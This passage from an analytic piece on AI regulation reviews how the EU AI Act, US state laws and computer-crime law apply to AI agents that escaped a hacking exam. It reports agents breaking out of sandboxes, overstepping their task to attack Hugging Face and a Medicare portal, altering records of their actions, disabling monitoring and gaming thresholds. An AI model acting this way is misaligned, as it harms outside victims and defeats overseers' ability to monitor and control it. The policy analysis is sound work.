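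The fines may not fully explain the result, because the governed firms also received a notice each round with their current status and advice on how to recover it. Firms normally make more of what they can produce cheaply, so those given only the written prohibition may not have realised they were breaking it. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the notices from that of the fines.

Another weakness is that the researchers judged collusion by specialisation and concentration, the same two measures the program used to decide whom to fine. A firm that learned to stay just below the thresholds would therefore have appeared to stop colluding. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds, and that a market with two firms is a narrow test. The method also requires an agent with something to lose in the next round, which an agent with a single flag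 to capture may not have.

### What software can specify

A program can enforce a rule only if someone can write down how to check it. Network scope is easy to check because a firewall only has to compare an address with a list, not judge what anyone meant. "Choose your quantities independently" is much harder to check, so the market program measured concentration instead.

The validity of a result is usually even harder to check. The settlement's ledger could show when a job was finished because the whole world was a simulation and the ledger had a complete record of it. A developer who receives software from an agent has no such record. She can run tests, but faulty software can pass them all, as the function that returned "yes" only for 2024 did.

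Software can only partly check many of the distinctions that agents encounter at work. For example, a filter could block the Philadelphia police website or every form on it, but it couldn't let real tips through and stop an invented one without a way to check whether anyone had seen the suspect.

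## Rules, audits and legal duties that rest on the distinctions

When software can't check whether an agent has crossed a line, such as the one between test and deployment, a court or regulator can still hold somebody responsible afterwards. But some of the same lines also determine when a legal duty begins. A developer may have few duties under a law while it tests a model and many once it sells the model, and a break-in is a crime only if the owner didn't authorise it. Such laws work well enough when people decide to move an activity across one of these lines. In July 2026, agents moved from a test to real systems without anyone deciding they should, and lawyers now disagree about which duties applied.

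### The European exclusions for research and testing

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model is on the market or in service. In the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Article 2(8) limits this exclusion: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion."

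Suppose a company in Lyon is building an AI system to sort job applications. While its engineers test the system on invented applicants, Article 2(8) excludes their work from the Act. If they test it on real applicants, they lose that exclusion, even if the company hasn't sold the system. If the company starts using the system to fill its own vacancies, it has put the system into service, because the Act's definition of that term includes a developer's own use. A university that built a similar system only to study how such systems go wrong could rely on the exclusion in Article 2(6).

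### An agent that leaves its test

The limit on real-world testing may not cover the attack on Hugging Face, even though the servers and their users were real. Article 3 defines such testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and verify that the system complies with the Act. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* adds that it involves human participants and prior approval from the authorities. OpenAI had not planned any such test. On this reading, a developer that openly arranges a trial on the internet loses the exclusion, while one whose agents escape from a badly built sandbox may keep it. Legislators are unlikely to have wanted this result, but they were probably thinking of planned trials.

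A better argument for applying the Act is that Article 2(8) exempts only work done before a model's release. About 5% of the attacking agents, roughly 35 of the 700, ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling. If it was on sale in the EU, the exemption would not cover testing it. The other agents ran an unreleased research model, and it is harder to argue that the Act applies to testing that one.

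The other argument relies on Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. That duty would make little sense if the Act excluded everything that happens during development. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a similar theory from people familiar with the European Commission's plans, who said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Lawyers who doubt this reply that the incidents happened during tests, which the Act excludes. No court has decided the question, and the Commission's case seems stronger for models it can show were already on the market.

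*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. According to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, such requests cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called the inquiries the first test of how the rules would be enforced.

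Virkkunen said on 9 October that the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The same day, the European Commission held a special meeting of its scientific panel about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. As Stanciuc notes, the Commission itself said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. It also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but its enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect and about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

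### Models that never leave the company

A company can use a model for real work for years without putting it on the market. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish this internal deployment from development because the system is already doing its job. Internally deployed systems often have fewer safeguards than the products customers buy, and more access, such as permission to change the company's code or start training runs.

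Under the AI Act, using a system internally in the EU seems to count as putting it into service. Kwon and Casper also think the exclusion for scientific research should not cover an AI that helps a company develop commercial models. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models refer only to placing a model on the market. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use can still fall under these rules because Recital 97 treats a model as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An agent is a model combined with tools, so this would cover most internal agents. Nobody has tested the argument, and it would not cover an agent that the company is still testing before deployment.

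Even a law that clearly covers internal systems may be hard to apply, because these systems change continually. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March its abilities may be very different, but the company may have judged each change too small to report.

Regulators also have little chance of noticing a system that a company uses internally. Customers, competitors and journalists may all find faults in a product the company sells, but a regulator has to learn that an internal system exists before it can ask for information about it. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site. One federal bill they examined would require developers to hand over code and model weights on request, but it would ban non-compliant deployment only for systems released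 outside the company.

When an agent attacks an outside organization, the victim can sometimes detect it, as Hugging Face did. But Services Australia learned of the breach of its Medicare portal only because OpenAI told it, almost three months later. Outsiders are even less likely to notice misconduct that stays inside a company. In October, OpenAI disclosed that internally deployed agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

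### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act go further on internal use than the federal bill. Their main duties apply to developers of the most capable models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Kwon and Casper compare the two laws in detail:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Internal use | Confidential risk summary every quarter | Confidential risk summary every quarter |
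| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Report if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Registration of developers | None | Every two years |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None |
| Independent check of what developers report | None | None |

Both laws require developers to describe how they assess the risk of a model evading oversight during internal use. Developers must also review their assessments before they deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", so the term might cover a hundred employees drafting emails with a model, or a single agent spending a week rewriting the company's security software.

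The reporting deadlines apply only to events that meet a legal definition. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, but the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. An incident can also qualify if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law exempts evaluations designed to elicit such deception. ExploitGym, the July exam, was designed to elicit hacking, so the exemption probably doesn't cover agents that altered records of their own actions. A developer could still argue that the risk of catastrophe was no greater than before.

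The deadlines would also have done little for the Australian government, because ordinary incident reports under these laws go to state officials, not to the owner of the system that an agent has broken into. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August and emailed Services Australia 29 days later. A report to state officials would have been due by 15 August under a 72-hour limit, or by 27 August under a 15-day limit.

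In July 2026, Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls this the first such requirement in any state (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor could check whether a company follows its own safety procedures, which the summaries in California and New York can't show.

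An annual audit may come too late to prevent an attack, however. The first agent left a file in OpenAI's shared software store on 8 May, 64 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. An audit on a random day of the year would have had about an 18% chance of falling in that period. Even outside that period, an audit could have exposed a longer-standing weakness, such as staff treating an alert as harmless because it came from a test.

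### Permission in computer-crime law

The main American computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, depends on whether access was authorised. One of its central provisions makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. The Supreme Court interpreted the clause on exceeding authorised access in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

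Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had access to a database of licence plates through his job. He agreed to look up a plate for money, in what turned out to be an FBI operation. Prosecutors argued that he had exceeded his access because he was allowed to use the database only for police work. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, holding that people exceed authorised access only if they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases. The majority compared this to asking whether a gate is up or down. Because Van Buren was allowed into the database, he had not exceeded his access, whatever his purpose.

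The decision means that a person can go outside the scope of a task without committing this crime. A head of payroll who opens salary records to choose a colleague's hotel may break her employer's rules, but the records are not off limits to her. The false tip to the Philadelphia police was sent through a form open to everyone, so the wrong was the tip's false content, not the access. But a person who ran commands on the Medicare server would be acting without authorisation, because the public was allowed to use the portal only to request figures.

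The Court did not decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether limits in contracts and policies count too. The answer matters for AI agents because many of their limits exist only in written instructions. It makes little difference to the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents got past technical barriers.

It is harder to decide whose intent counts. OpenAI's staff wanted the agents to attack the exam's targets and didn't know the agents had moved on to Hugging Face. The agents chose that target themselves, and some wrote that they had no permission to attack it. Such a note would be strong evidence against a human intruder. But an agent is not a legal person, and a company is normally guilty of a crime that requires intent only because of what its employees did and intended.

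Prosecutors can't easily avoid the problem by alleging recklessness, because the statute's offence of recklessly causing damage still requires somebody to have intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. Prosecutors would have a stronger case against managers who knew that agents were attacking outsiders and let them continue. The alert that OpenAI's staff received in June doesn't establish such knowledge, since the activity they traced was mainly on the company's own network.

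The Justice Department's policy on good-faith research is similarly difficult to apply, because it depends on the researcher's purpose. OpenAI's exam had a legitimate research purpose, but the agents that entered Hugging Face did so to learn how the exam was scored. Civil law is simpler to apply, since a court can often order a company to stop a dangerous practice or pay for the harm without finding that anyone intended the harm.

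### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a civil suit against OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which apply whether or not a company has released the product that caused the trouble.

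The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws and without proper oversight. It alleges that the company missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and that it misled the public by promising secure sandboxes and close monitoring. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

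OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. In The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), he also objected that the suit seems to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He told Boone that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with the attorney general.

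The objection about other laboratories could help OpenAI show that its precautions were no worse than the industry norm. But it also supports the claim that the company should have expected trouble. In May, two months before the attack, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from sandboxes. The warnings on OpenAI's own systems in May and June are stronger evidence. The figure of 80 is harder to interpret without knowing how serious each case was, since losing control could mean anything from a forbidden web search to an intrusion.

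Public nuisance may be the harder claim because a public nuisance must affect a community or a considerable number of people, and the best-documented victim is one company. According to the complaint, any service connected to the internet could be attacked next, so the court may have to decide how much the risk of future attacks counts.

### Duties that do not depend on the stage

Legislators could avoid some of these disputes by tying duties to what a model can do, or to what it has done, instead of whether it is on sale. If duties depended on capability, a developer would have to contain and monitor any model that could break into ordinary company networks, even during training. But developers learn what a model can do by testing it, and the test itself may be dangerous. A rule could therefore presume that a new model is at least as capable as the developer's last one until tests show otherwise.

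A rule triggered by an effect is easier to apply. For example, a developer might have to tell a system's owner within 72 hours of learning that one of its agents had entered the system without permission. The duty would apply whether the agent was being trained, being tested or working for a customer. Such a rule would have covered Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and the real companies in Anthropic's incidents. It would not prevent the first intrusion, so a legislature would need both kinds of rule.

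The same reasoning applies to outside evaluators. European regulators already ask developers about external evaluation, and more external evaluation means more organisations running dangerous models with their safeguards off. To prevent misunderstandings like the one behind Anthropic's incidents, a contract or law could require the developer and evaluator to record who isolates the machines, who checks the isolation before the test and who watches the agents. Government testers should meet the same standard, since the UK AI Security Institute's agents also attacked real people. Small evaluators may find the standard expensive to meet. A developer could host the test for them, but it would then control the environment in which outsiders are supposed to judge its model.

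### Investigating incidents and stopping tests

After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that developers log such incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes what these investigations would cover. Investigators would establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning changed, whether the agents deceived anyone and whether they might have done something worse. Investigators would then look for the cause in training and assess whether the developer's planned remedies would address it.

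Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and suggests starting with narrower inquiries to establish the basic facts sooner.

METR's own inquiry at OpenAI was far more limited and took place on terms the company had agreed to. An investigator with a legal right of access would not need a company's invitation. In September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI suggested adapting the incident reporting and independent scrutiny used in aviation and medicine, but warned that they might not be enough for more capable agents (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026).

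An investigation comes too late to stop a test that is going wrong. California's whistleblower protections are also too slow to help much. They give covered employees an anonymous channel for concerns and monthly updates on the company's response, but the agents spread through Hugging Face's network within hours. So somebody on call has to be able to stop a run without asking permission.

A person with the power to stop a test run also needs a reason to use it. An employee who halts an expensive run will probably have to explain the lost time, while one who lets it continue is rarely blamed unless something goes badly wrong. A rule could reverse this incentive by requiring the run to stop automatically after a serious alert and a named manager to approve any restart. The record of that approval would also help a court by showing what the manager knew when the test continued.

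### The case against heavier duties

The main objection to these proposals is that they would discourage testing and disclosure. Kwon and Casper warn that drawing the line between research and deployment too narrowly could burden legitimate research and deter useful experiments. If a law made tests of hacking ability much more expensive, some developers might test less and discover a model's dangers only after release, when many more people can use it.

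Developers find many incidents, including the Medicare breach, by searching their own records, and a company that expected a fine for every incident it found would have a reason to search less and so disclose less. The California complaint gives such a company another reason to be cautious about disclosure, since it uses OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control against OpenAI.

A law can reduce this effect by setting a higher penalty for hiding an incident than for reporting one. Let *r* be what a company expects to lose by reporting an incident, *h* what it would lose if outsiders discovered that it had hidden it, and *q* the chance that they would. Leaving reputation and conscience aside, it pays to report when

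r < q × h

If reporting an incident would cost a company $2 million in legal trouble and outsiders would discover one hidden incident in ten, the penalty for hiding it must exceed $20 million for hiding to cost more than reporting on average. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation of the act at $1 million. At the same odds, the expected fine is at most $100,000, or 0.02% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties.

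Lower penalties for prompt reports would help, but complete immunity would go too far, because victims would have to pay for the damage and a company could keep running unsafe tests as long as it reported each accident. A company that doesn't search its records has nothing to report, so the law would also have to require a reasonable search. Independent auditors could check whether a company complied, because they can see how many records it searched even when it found nothing.
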